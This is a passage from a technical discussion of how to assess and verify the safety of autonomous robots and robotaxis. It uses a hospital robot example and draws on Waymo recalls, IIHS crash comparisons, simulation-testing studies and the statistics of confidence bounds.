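Waymo responded differently to a flood in April 2026, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records a recall of 3,791 vehicles, with this restriction as the interim remedy and the final remedy still in development.

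Shrinking the operating domain is quick because it needs no new driving software. It works only as well as the operator can predict where the excluded condition will occur, and a forecast can miss a cloudburst. The restriction can also move the risk elsewhere. Cars that avoid freeways spend more time on streets with pedestrians, and robots that avoid a lobby may take a longer route through a ward.

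Deciding whether to lift the restriction is harder for the operator. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones near Phoenix and San Francisco, according to The Washington Times (2026). NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the recall of 3,871 vehicles and a restriction on freeway driving until an update was ready. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, according to a summary of the recall.

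By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide, and a new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Lifting a restriction is a new stage and needs its own evidence. Under the zero-failure rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closed zones, all handled correctly, to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000. It could collect these encounters in simulation, on test tracks and with safety drivers on board.

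### What to record and where to report it

Reassessment requires knowing which software version was running during each hour of the record. Waymo could identify the 3,067 affected cars because it knew which software each had run. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging every decision with the software version, configuration, sensor inputs and labels for the operating conditions, so that an assessor can select, for example, dry daytime driving with one version. For the hospital, the configuration must include the planner's weights. The log must also include the number of meetings on each ward, because an assessor can't tell from the number of breaches alone whether an update made things better or worse.

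The manufacturer can use recorded sensor inputs to replay past encounters with new software. A laser scanner that measures 1,000 distances ten times a second, at two bytes each, produces less than a gigabyte in a 12-hour shift. The whole fleet would produce about 170 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store for a year.

The school-bus case also shows the value of a record that the manufacturer does not control. Bus drivers had not reported Waymo's cars to the Austin district. District staff found the violations by reviewing video from cameras on the buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A hospital could likewise use its corridor cameras to check a sample of the robots' logs.

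Makers of driverless cars in the United States must report certain crashes to NHTSA under a 2021 order. NHTSA (2026) states that when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. Crash reports would not have revealed the school-bus fault because there was no collision. A media report prompted the first investigation.

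Reporting for other robots is more fragmented. American employers must tell the workplace safety regulator within 24 hours if a work accident puts an employee in hospital, but this rule covers injured nurses, not injured patients or visitors. The Machine Record, a private register of incidents with commercial robots, relies partly on the press. Its entry on the school-bus inquiry cites three news articles and no document from the regulator. A robot that knocks over a patient on a ward may never make the news. The hospital should therefore use the purchase contract to require the manufacturer to share data from all its customers on contacts, breaches and operating hours for each software version.

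## Testing whether the assessment method is reliable

The assessor's work ends in a number, such as an upper confidence bound of 0.8 breaches per 1,000 hours. How far to trust it depends on how often the method behind it has been right before. To find out, she can treat the method itself as the thing under test. Five kinds of evidence bear on it:

| Evidence | How to gather it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
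| Recovery of known failure rates | Build controllers whose rates only the tester knows, and compare the assessor's bounds with the truth | Constructed faults may be simpler than real ones |
| Detection of known bugs | Apply the method to old software that engineers later repaired, or to software with a planted bug | Bug records hold only what somebody noticed |
| Agreement between teams | Have two teams assess the same robot without contact | Both can make the same mistake |
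| Recorded predictions | Fix the predictions before deployment and compare them with the field record | One fleet gives few comparisons |
| Rejection of unsafe controllers | Mix controllers known to be unsafe among the candidates | A method that rejects everything passes |

### Controllers with known failure rates

Suppose a tester caps the simulated hospital robot at 0.25 metres per second, so that it cannot break the speed limit near people. The tester then adds a fault that makes it drive at full speed towards anyone pushing a drip stand when the floor is wet and the load is heavy. If these three conditions are independent and have probabilities of 1 in 50, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20 in the simulator's operational profile, the true breach rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 meetings. The tester builds 20 controllers with different faults and breach rates and gives them to the assessor, who calculates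 a 95 percent upper bound on each one's breach rate.

A miss is a bound that lies below the true rate. A sound method should produce one miss in 20 on average, and the chance of four or more is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{20-k} \approx 1.6\%$$

Four misses are therefore a good reason to distrust the method. Three or fewer are weak evidence in its favour, because 20 controllers are too few to expose a moderately bad method:

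| True miss rate of the method | Chance of four or more misses in 20 |
|---|---|
| 5% (as claimed) | 1.6% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 89% |

To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 5 percent, the assessor needs to test 59 controllers without a miss, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. If there is one miss, she needs 93. A method that misses exactly 5 percent of the time, as intended, has only a 5 percent chance of passing with 59 controllers, and one that misses 1 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance, so in practice only methods that err on the side of caution will pass.

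The tester should also record how far each upper bound lies above the true breach rate, because a method that always gives a bound of "fewer than one breach per meeting" would never set the bound too low but would be useless.

### Why frequent failures are an easier test

Nobody knows a real planner's true breach rate in advance, so the tester has to measure it by running the simulator until enough breaches occur. This takes relatively few simulated meetings if the rate is 1 breach in 100, but a very large number if it is 1 in 4 million. Testers may therefore be tempted to check a method on frequent failures and assume that it works for rare ones.

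A common textbook formula shows what can go wrong. It takes the observed breach rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs and adds 1.645 standard errors:

$$\hat{p} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With 10,000 runs per controller, its real miss rates are:

| True breach rate | Expected breaches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

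Most assessors would accept the results in the first two rows. In the last two, most or all of the misses come from batches with no breaches, for which the formula gives an upper bound of zero. The zero-failure rule fixes this defect, but an assessor who had calibrated only on frequent failures would not have discovered it.

Rare failures also tend to have different causes from common ones. A planner that breaches the requirement in 1 meeting in 100 probably does so under one or two ordinary conditions, which almost any set of tests will include. One that breaches it in 1 meeting in 100,000 may do so only when an unusual person, an unusual floor and a badly timed sensor fault coincide. A search that reliably finds the simple failures may still miss the others. The tester should therefore plant faults that cause failures at the rates the safety case claims, including some faults that need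 several conditions at once. Even then, the faults a tester invents will differ from those programmers make.

### Replaying old bugs

Software repositories record real faults. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, searched 29,081 changes to ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, planes and rovers, and identified 228 that repaired a bug. Only 10 of the bugs needed physical hardware to reproduce, 13 needed events to happen at the same time, and 22 depended on surroundings such as wind. At least 183 of the 228, or 80 percent, therefore needed none of the three, although the researchers had expected most of the bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation.

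One of the bugs appeared when an operator sent the "arm" command, which readies the motors, to a copter that was already armed. After the operator disarmed it, the copter could not be armed again. A tester can trigger this with four commands, without needing specific weather conditions. But 81 of the bugs appeared only under particular configurations, so a method that tests only one standard set-up could miss more than a third of them.

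These figures cover the bugs that simulation could find, which are more than a method has actually found. The researchers classified most bugs by reading the repairs, and they demonstrated their own test tool on three. They also note that simple bugs may dominate the record because they are easier for users to report and for developers to repair.

Other work on drones supports that worry. *Avis* (2021) started with 394 bug reports for ArduPilot and a second autopilot, PX4, but kept only 215 after removing duplicates, false reports and reports too vague to reproduce. *A study on software bugs in unmanned aircraft systems* found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of bug-related crashes in these two autopilots, and that the repositories under-reported how often sensor bugs occur and how much harm they do. A method that detects 90 percent of recorded bugs may therefore detect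 a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

Some bugs never appear in a simulator. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a months-long struggle with a take-off fault that occurred in about one of every seven real take-offs but never in simulation. Twenty real take-offs would have given a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

### The weeding robot

The most informative comparison of simulation and field tests for a ground robot involves Oz, a 120-kilogram machine that weeds between rows of vegetables. For *The virtual lands of Oz* (2020), Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues generated 80 random virtual fields and ran the robot's real software five times in each. The 400 runs took about 24 hours. The researchers analysed the failures before they saw what the manufacturer, Naïo, had found in five sessions of field tests on farms.

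| Problem | Field tests | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty U-turns | Found | Found |
| Wrong course after losing sight of a row | Found | Found |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found | Found after an added check |
| One marker stake seen as two | Found | Missed |
| Skidding | Found | Missed |
| U-turns that need too much room | Missed | Found |
| Late stop after an error | Not a real fault | False alarm |
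| Excess speed downhill | Not a real fault | False alarm |

Simulation reproduced three of the five problems seen in the field. The third should not count fully, because the researchers wrote the check that revealed it after they had learned of the problem. Even if it is counted fully, the 95 percent interval for the share of field problems that the method finds runs from 15 to 95 percent. Simulation missed the other two problems because the simulated camera images were too clean and the simulated wheels did not slip realistically.

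The result was still valuable to Naïo. The company had been running one or a few simulated missions before each field session, and these had not revealed the U-turn fault that caused most of the failures on the farms. It later rewrote the U-turn software from scratch, replaced its simulator with a lighter one, and began running more varied tests.

The study shows why an assessor should not count failures as if they were faults. Of the 400 runs, 192 failed, but three-quarters of those failures involved the U-turn. Identical runs also gave different results in 23 of the 80 fields. Five runs per field revealed failures in 48 fields, whereas one run per field would have revealed failures in about 38 on average.

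An earlier study of Mana, an experimental robot for rough ground, had a more favourable result. Robert and colleagues report that only 1 of Mana's 33 navigation bugs needed a highly realistic simulator, because it involved mechanical vibration. In both this study and the ArduPilot one, researchers checked whether simulation could reproduce bugs that were already understood, whereas the Oz testers had to find the bugs without that knowledge.

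### Tests that outperform the developers

Besides testing a method on old bugs, evaluators can apply it to current software and compare what it finds with what the developers already know. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) did this for a small drone, using fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. The fuzzer revealed seven types of failure in how the drone switches between flight modes. The developers had found only one of these in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

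The team then tried six of the failures on a physical drone. Four occurred as predicted, and in one of those a pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two did not occur, apparently because the simulator modelled the drone's flight boundary poorly. For an assessor, it is more worrying that the developers' test programme had missed six of the seven known failure types despite hundreds of flights.

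*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation based Testing* (2025) reports a similar result on a smaller scale for industrial ground robots. An automated search generated obstacle courses for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot, and revealed failures that manual testing often missed.

A manufacturer testing its own assessment method can start with *ROBUST* (2024), a collection of 221 bugs from seven systems built on ROS. Each bug comes with a runnable copy of the defective version. The tester should mix in repaired versions and hide which is which, because otherwise a method could score 100 percent by reporting a bug every time.

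### Competitions between test tools

Researchers also compare test generators in competitions. In the one that supplied the data for Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues, each tool must generate virtual roads on which a simulated car drifts out of its lane. All the tools use the same car, simulator and rules for a valid road. Two of the three generators in the data evolve the road's curvature, and the third, AmbieGen, runs an evolutionary search with two objectives.

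A tool that wins such a contest is good at finding failures on roads of this kind, which helps developers, but the contest does not test how well the tool estimates a failure rate. The share of failures in a published data set may also be an artefact of how the tests were selected. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, drew 6,122 tests so that half were failures, because this suited their analysis.

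A contest for assessment methods would need its own scoring rule. The organisers could hide the failure rates of several dozen controllers and ask each team for an upper bound on every rate. They could then penalise a bound heavily if it is below the true rate, and lightly if it is needlessly high.

### When two teams assess the same robot

If two competent teams study the hospital robot separately and one reports 0.5 breaches per 1,000 hours and the other 5, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison is useful only if the teams work independently. Teams that share a simulator also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence about the physical robot.

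Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement. Suppose both teams sort 100 logged contacts into harmful and harmless, each labels 10 percent harmful, and they agree on 90. Two teams that labelled at random in these proportions would already agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so these teams disagree a good deal about what counts as harm.

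Published robotics research contains few figures on how often experts agree, and the available figures cover narrower judgements than a whole safety assessment. In the ArduPilot study, two researchers who knew the software well disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels, such as whether a bug occurred only in special surroundings. Chur and colleagues had pairs of experts decide which papers belonged in their review of robot testing. The pairs agreed on 50 percent of 60 papers when they saw only the titles, and on 71 percent of 160 when they read the abstracts. Assessing a robot involves hundreds of decisions at least as difficult as these.

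Two teams can also help to estimate what both have missed. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it finds half of all faults, there are 20 in total:

$$N = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the teams have found 16 faults, which leaves about 4 still to be found. This estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If some faults are hard for every team to find, as with the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs, more than 4 remain.

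### Controllers that should fail

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons among the images of real bags. An assessment method needs a similar test, in which robots known to be unsafe are mixed in with the others, because people who assess one acceptable robot after another can come to expect the next one to pass.

In the hospital example, the tester could submit the planner with a clearance weight of 0.1, which drives at the patient, and another that is safe around everyone except children on scooters. If the method rejects 59 different unsafe planners and accepts none, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it would accept fewer than 5 percent of unsafe planners from the same source. The tester also has to include safe planners and count how many the method rejects.

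An unsafe planner with twice the permitted rate of breaches is a much better test than one with a hundred times that rate, which almost any method will reject. A commercial planner that fails to meet its target may well miss it by a similarly small margin. The test should also cover the whole process, including the physical runs, because a controller can pass in a simulator like the one in the rover study and then fail on a physical robot.

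### Whether safety cases make systems safer

A safety case is also part of the method, and there is little evidence for its benefits. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in 2011 that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or explained how to write one, and that nobody had carefully compared the approach with its alternatives. In 2017 David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reported to NASA on a year-long investigation in which they reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified the seven main benefits claimed for safety cases and set out the evidence for and against each. Their report is a useful summary of expert opinion, but it does not measure accidents.

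Records from before and after a change in the law are hard to interpret. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and procedures. If accidents then fell, nobody could say how much of the fall came from the safety cases. The Nimrod loss is similarly weak evidence against safety cases, because one bad safety case does not show how the others performed.

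A direct trial is conceivable for robots. Half of a group of hospitals would require a full safety case, and the other half would require only conformity with a standard. If the safety case halved the rate of harmful contacts from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 hours, each half would need about 4.6 million operating hours for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Five fleets of 200 robots produce that many hours in a year. Differences between hospitals would increase the hours needed.

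Testing the review would be quicker. A tester could plant flaws in copies of the hospital's safety case, such as brake tests from an older model or a monitor that shares the planner's scanner, and count how many each reviewer finds. Testers could base these on flaws found in real safety cases. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues catalogued the faulty reasoning in three industrial safety arguments. A good result would show that reviewers can detect bad arguments, but not that their reviews reduce injuries.

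### Predictions and the field record

The strongest evidence would come from predictions that the assessor cannot adjust afterwards. Before the robots enter 20 new wards, she could write down the highest number of breaches she expects in each ward's first 1,000 hours. If she believes the rate is 1 per 1,000 hours, she would write 3, because the chance of four or more would be only 2 percent. She would then give the list to someone else, and the manufacturer would not change the software until the hours are complete.

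The 20 wards are not 20 independent tests of her method, because the same planner runs in all of them and one wrong assumption could invalidate every prediction. The operator will also discover unsafe controllers that the method accepted but not safe ones that it rejected, because rejected controllers never go into service.

A record that only the operator compiles is also open to doubt, so outside analysis matters. The most detailed example so far concerns cars.

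### The insurance institute's study of Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in July 2026. The comparison was difficult mainly because driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact to the regulator, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

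In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports from all operators of self-driving cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged duplicates and removed incidents that did not belong, which left 736 crashes. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They kept 159 crashes, including doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

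Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68 percent with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75. Both figures leave out freeways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time. The results varied widely by city:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
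|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so the 95 percent interval for Waymo's rate there is wide, from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Its cars could have been far safer than human drivers or several times as dangerous.

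The overall figure hardly depends on where each group drove, even though the cities differ so much. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, compared with 43 percent of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities makes the average human rate 3.84 and the reduction 67 percent.

The judgement about which crashes to count matters more. The researchers excluded 308 minor crashes of driverless Waymo cars. If they had counted them all, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4, well above the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308, or 45 percent. Police involvement gives some support to their classification. It was recorded in 16 percent of the reports they excluded, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 68 percent of those they were sure about counting.

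The study provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in these miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over the same distance, and at that rate there is a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Teoh and colleagues emphasise that a lower rate than that of human drivers, who include drunk and distracted ones, does not make a system "safe".

### Comparison with Waymo's own figures

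Waymo's own comparison, which covers its 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. The institute's reduction for injury crashes was 81 percent. The rates behind these two percentages are much further apart:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars, institute | Waymo cars, company | Human drivers, institute | Human drivers, company |
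|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| All areas | 0.28 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 3.77 |

The company's figures cover a longer period than the institute's, and its total includes Atlanta. The company also counts minor alleged injuries that the institute left out, which helps to explain why it reports higher rates for its own cars. For human drivers, it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the institute's human rates by 0.68 to account for this gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost exactly the company's numbers. For San Francisco it gives 1.87, and the company's figure is still 3.6 times higher.

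The choice of area probably explains much of that gap. Waymo weights its human crash rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and crashes are more common in dense districts. The institute used a region that includes Oakland and other places outside Waymo's territory. Both choices are defensible, but the institute's figures show 76 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo's show 90 percent fewer. An assessor who needs a cautious figure should use the institute's.

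The results for Austin look different with more data. The company has now recorded 21 million miles there, nearly 40 times the institute's sample, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers.

According to Claims Journal (2026), Waymo said that the institute's study validates its earlier analysis of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, which had found 79 percent fewer injury crashes. The study does support Waymo's calculation, because the institute checked the company's arithmetic and assumptions with a different method. But most of those 56.7 million miles were also in the institute's study, and both analyses rely on mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplied. The institute could not run a similar check on Waymo's competitors because, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes, no other major robotaxi operator volunteers its driverless mileage.

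The study therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in the areas and years it covers. It does not test how Waymo decides that a new release is ready. Waymo also treats these as separate questions, and uses a safety case before deployment to claim that a release is "safe enough". Good software can produce a low crash rate even if the release tests are poor at catching faults, and the school-bus fault would not have changed the crash rate because it caused no collisions. To judge the tests, an outsider would need the crash rate that Waymo predicted for each release before deploying it, and the test results for releases that later proved faulty.

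## Where assessment cannot give a guarantee

An assessment method that has been right about every controller so far can still be wrong about the next one. Suppose the hospital's planner passes tests in 10,000 different scenes. A programmer could write a second planner that stores those scenes, copies the first planner's commands in each of them, and drives at the nearest person in every other scene. Both planners would get identical test results, so the hospital couldn't tell from the results which one it had bought. A programmer could do the same for any finite set of tests that leaves some scene untried.

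Volkswagen did something similar until 2015, selling diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. A manufacturer can also build such a controller by accident. For example, if a planner ignores people for one second after a lift door jams, tests in which no door jams will not reveal the fault.

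An assessor has to assume something about untested scenes to draw a general conclusion from test results. She might assume that the robot behaves similarly in similar scenes, or that the tests are a random sample of real use.

### The price of assuming smooth behaviour

If a small change in the scene changes the safety margin only a little, each test also covers similar scenes. Suppose a meeting has ten parameters, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the tester tries every combination of ten values for each, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. Every real meeting is then within 0.05 of some grid point on all ten parameters. If a shift of 0.05 in one parameter changes the margin by at most 1 centimetre per second, shifting all ten by that much changes it by at most 10. A margin above 10 centimetres per second at every grid point would therefore prove that no breach occurs between them.

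A grid with ten values for each of ten parameters has $10^{10}$ points, or 10 billion tests. At 2 seconds per test, one computer would need more than 600 years to run them all, and an eleventh parameter would make that ten times longer.

The assumption is also false for this planner. In the lift lobby, with a clearance weight of 0.4, the command to drive straight at the patient scores 1.20. If a parked bed stands 3.04 metres along the curve to the left, the command to follow that curve scores 1.204, so the robot turns away. If a porter pushes the bed 8 centimetres closer, the curve scores 1.196, so the robot drives at the patient at full speed. Any planner that picks the highest-scoring command can change its choice abruptly like this after a small change in its surroundings.

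An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes can usually rely on it to carry 20. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning rarely works for software, because software failures come from specific combinations of events and seldom from too much of an identifiable stress.

### What a random sample covers

Random sampling doesn't require smooth behaviour, and the number of tests it needs doesn't depend on the number of parameters. After 30,000 random tests without a breach, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of a breach is 1 in 10,000, whether a meeting has three parameters or 300. But the bound applies only to the operational profile that the tester sampled.

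Suppose the profile changes from $p$ to $q$, for example because the robots move to a new ward. As before, $f(x)$ is 1 if scenario $x$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability then changes by

$$R_q - R_p = \sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)f(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,q(x)>p(x)} \big(q(x)-p(x)\big) = d$$

The rise is largest when the robot fails in exactly the scenarios that have become more common. Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn the old profile into the new one. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves the general version, in which outcomes can have any score within a fixed range.

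If the tested rate is 1 in 100,000 meetings and the distance is 0.001, the new rate can be as high as

$$0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101$$

or about 1 in 1,000. This would happen if 1 meeting in 1,000 on the new ward were with a child on a scooter, the old ward had no such children, and the robot failed every time. The result is 40 times the limit in claim B.

The bound is a worst case and ignores the direction of the change. In the winter-to-summer example of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the share of hazardous scenarios falls by 5 percentage points. The distance is therefore at least 0.05, and the bound allows the failure probability to rise by that much, even though summer is easier. An assessor who believes that summer is probably no worse can avoid this, but that belief is another assumption.

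Measuring the distance does not help much either. If the breach rate starts at 1 in 100,000, the distance must be no more than 0.000015 to keep the rate below 1 in 40,000. The hospital would have to record 200,000 meetings on the new ward to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one example of a new kind of meeting that occurs with a frequency of 0.000015. That would take 5,000 hours of operation. Running for 3,000 hours without a breach would support claim B directly.

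An assessor can do better if she knows which kinds of meeting may become more common. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work this out for reactor protection systems, assuming that only the mix of demands changes. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of real use and the system has passed all $n_i$ tests of it, the 95 percent upper bound is approximately

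$$\ln 20 \times \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

because the worst case puts all the failures in the kind with the fewest tests for its share. In their example, 3,000 passed tests give a bound of 1 in 1,000. One kind of demand, expected in 0.2 percent of cases, accounts for only six of those tests. If it turns out to make up 10.2 percent of cases, the bound rises to about 1 in 25 by their exact calculation. With 300 extra tests of that one kind, it would have risen only to about 1 in 450. The hospital could similarly give rare patients and wet floors more tests than their expected share. But the formula gives no useful bound for a kind of meeting that has no tests at all.

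Guarantees for trained networks can also fail outside the conditions they were calibrated for. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrated a safety filter for robot-arm controllers so that no more than 5 percent of the actions it let through would break a safety limit. The median violation rate stayed below 5 percent when the tasks and objects changed, but rose to 8.7 percent when one test setting was outside its calibrated range.

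### Hazards nobody listed

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Tests based only on the designers' list of situations would probably have omitted jaywalking pedestrians too.

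A Good-Turing estimate shows how likely such surprises are without identifying them, but the hospital can still adopt precautions that work for many hazards at once. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes how a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian in October 2023, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath. In a second article, Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if the car had waited for remote confirmation before moving again. The hospital could similarly require a robot to stay still after any contact until a member of staff releases it, which would help whatever caused the contact.

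### People who change their behaviour

Suppose 1 person in 1,000 steps in front of a moving robot at close range during the robots' first month on a ward. After a year of watching the robots stop, 1 in 100 does. If the robots hit a fixed share of these people, the rate of these collisions rises tenfold with the same software. The first month's record, although accurate at the time, now understates the risk on the ward.

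He and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour that depends on the robot as adversarial. The assessor assumes that people will do the most dangerous thing that can reasonably be expected, instead of estimating how often they will do it. This is safer than relying on old data, but, as with the hurrying nurse, it makes the robot move very slowly through every busy corridor.

### Deliberate interference

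Residual risk is an average over normal use, so it is a poor guide to the risk from someone who deliberately creates a dangerous scenario. For example, if a laser scanner cannot detect a visitor wrapped in a foil blanket, this may cause one collision in 40 million ordinary encounters, but a person who discovers the flaw can cause a collision whenever they like.

The proposal by He and colleagues does not cover security, so the hospital needs a separate analysis of what someone could do with foil or tape, or with access to the computer that sends out software updates. An intruder who controlled that computer could alter all 200 robots in one night, however many hours they had run safely on the previous software.

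### One defect in every robot

A software fault can be present in a whole fleet, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars because they might enter closed freeway construction zones, and that the regulator listed the fault as present in every recalled vehicle.

An average rate of harmful contacts hides the risk of many robots failing at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a clock error makes all 200 hospital robots hit someone on the same afternoon. That adds an average of two harmful contacts a year, and the target allows almost nine, so the fleet could meet its target despite the risk of injuring 200 people in a day.

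Operating hours provide almost no evidence against a failure caused by a clock error that all the robots share. If such a failure happens once a century on average, the 125-day test would miss it 99.7 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that it happens less often than that, the hospital would need 300 years without one. Running 2,000 robots instead of 200 would not shorten the wait, because the additional robots would have the same error.

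American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of 3 minutes of downtime a year until the outage of 15 January 1990, according to Littlewood and Strigini. On that day a fault in the switches' shared software disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours, 180 times the yearly allowance.

Robots can also fail together when each one acts sensibly. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars successfully crossed about 7,000 dark traffic signals, but their software sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late and cars stalled. Some of the stalled cars blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, says that such a jam may be hard to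 clear for a system that treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. A test with one car cannot reveal this problem, so the hospital should test how its whole fleet behaves in a power cut, when the corridors have to stay clear.

### Many rare causes

Suppose 1,000 different faults each cause one harmful contact in 100 million hours. Together they cause one in 100,000 hours, exactly the hospital's limit. The fleet would have eight or nine contacts a year, nearly all with different causes. If the manufacturer repaired each fault perfectly after its first contact, it would remove about 84 of the 1,000 in ten years and lower the rate by about 8 percent.

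The manufacturer can measure this total rate from the operating record, but investigating past contacts shows it little about what will cause future ones. After ten years, tests that covered every known cause would still miss the causes of more than 90 percent of the original risk. A search might find some of the other faults earlier, but the manufacturer could not tell how many remained.

### Three views of what an assessor can promise

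Researchers disagree about which assumptions a safety claim should rest on. Applied to the hospital, the three main views lead to different promises:

| View | What the hospital could promise | What it would still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a limit on the failure probability | The breach rate is below a stated limit | The limits on the simulator's errors are correct |
| Restrict the robot until a proof is possible | A moving robot never touches anyone | Sensors, brakes and people stay within the model's limits |
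| Claim only what operation supports | Fewer than 1 harmful contact per 100,000 hours, after 300,000 clean hours | Future use resembles past use |

**Provable limits on probability.** He and colleagues want to replace both absolute proof and plain testing. They argue that absolute proof takes too much computation for a robot in a complex setting and makes the robot too cautious. Plain simulation is practical but may underestimate the risk. Their alternative is to prove that the failure probability is below a threshold, and then to keep lowering the threshold as the system improves. A sufficient condition is

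$$\hat{R} + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{robot}} + E_{\text{surroundings}} < \theta$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the simulated failure rate, $\theta$ the threshold, and the three $E$ terms are the errors from limited sampling, from the simulated robot and from the simulated surroundings.

The inequality is correct, but the last two errors are hard to bound. Suppose the simulated breach rate is 1 in 100,000 meetings, with a sampling error of 0.3 in 100,000. Claim B allows 2.5 in 100,000, so those two errors can total at most 1.2 in 100,000. A hundred clean matched runs cannot rule out an error of 3 percent, which is 2,500 times that allowance. The error from the surroundings can be as large as the total variation distance between the simulated profile and the real one.

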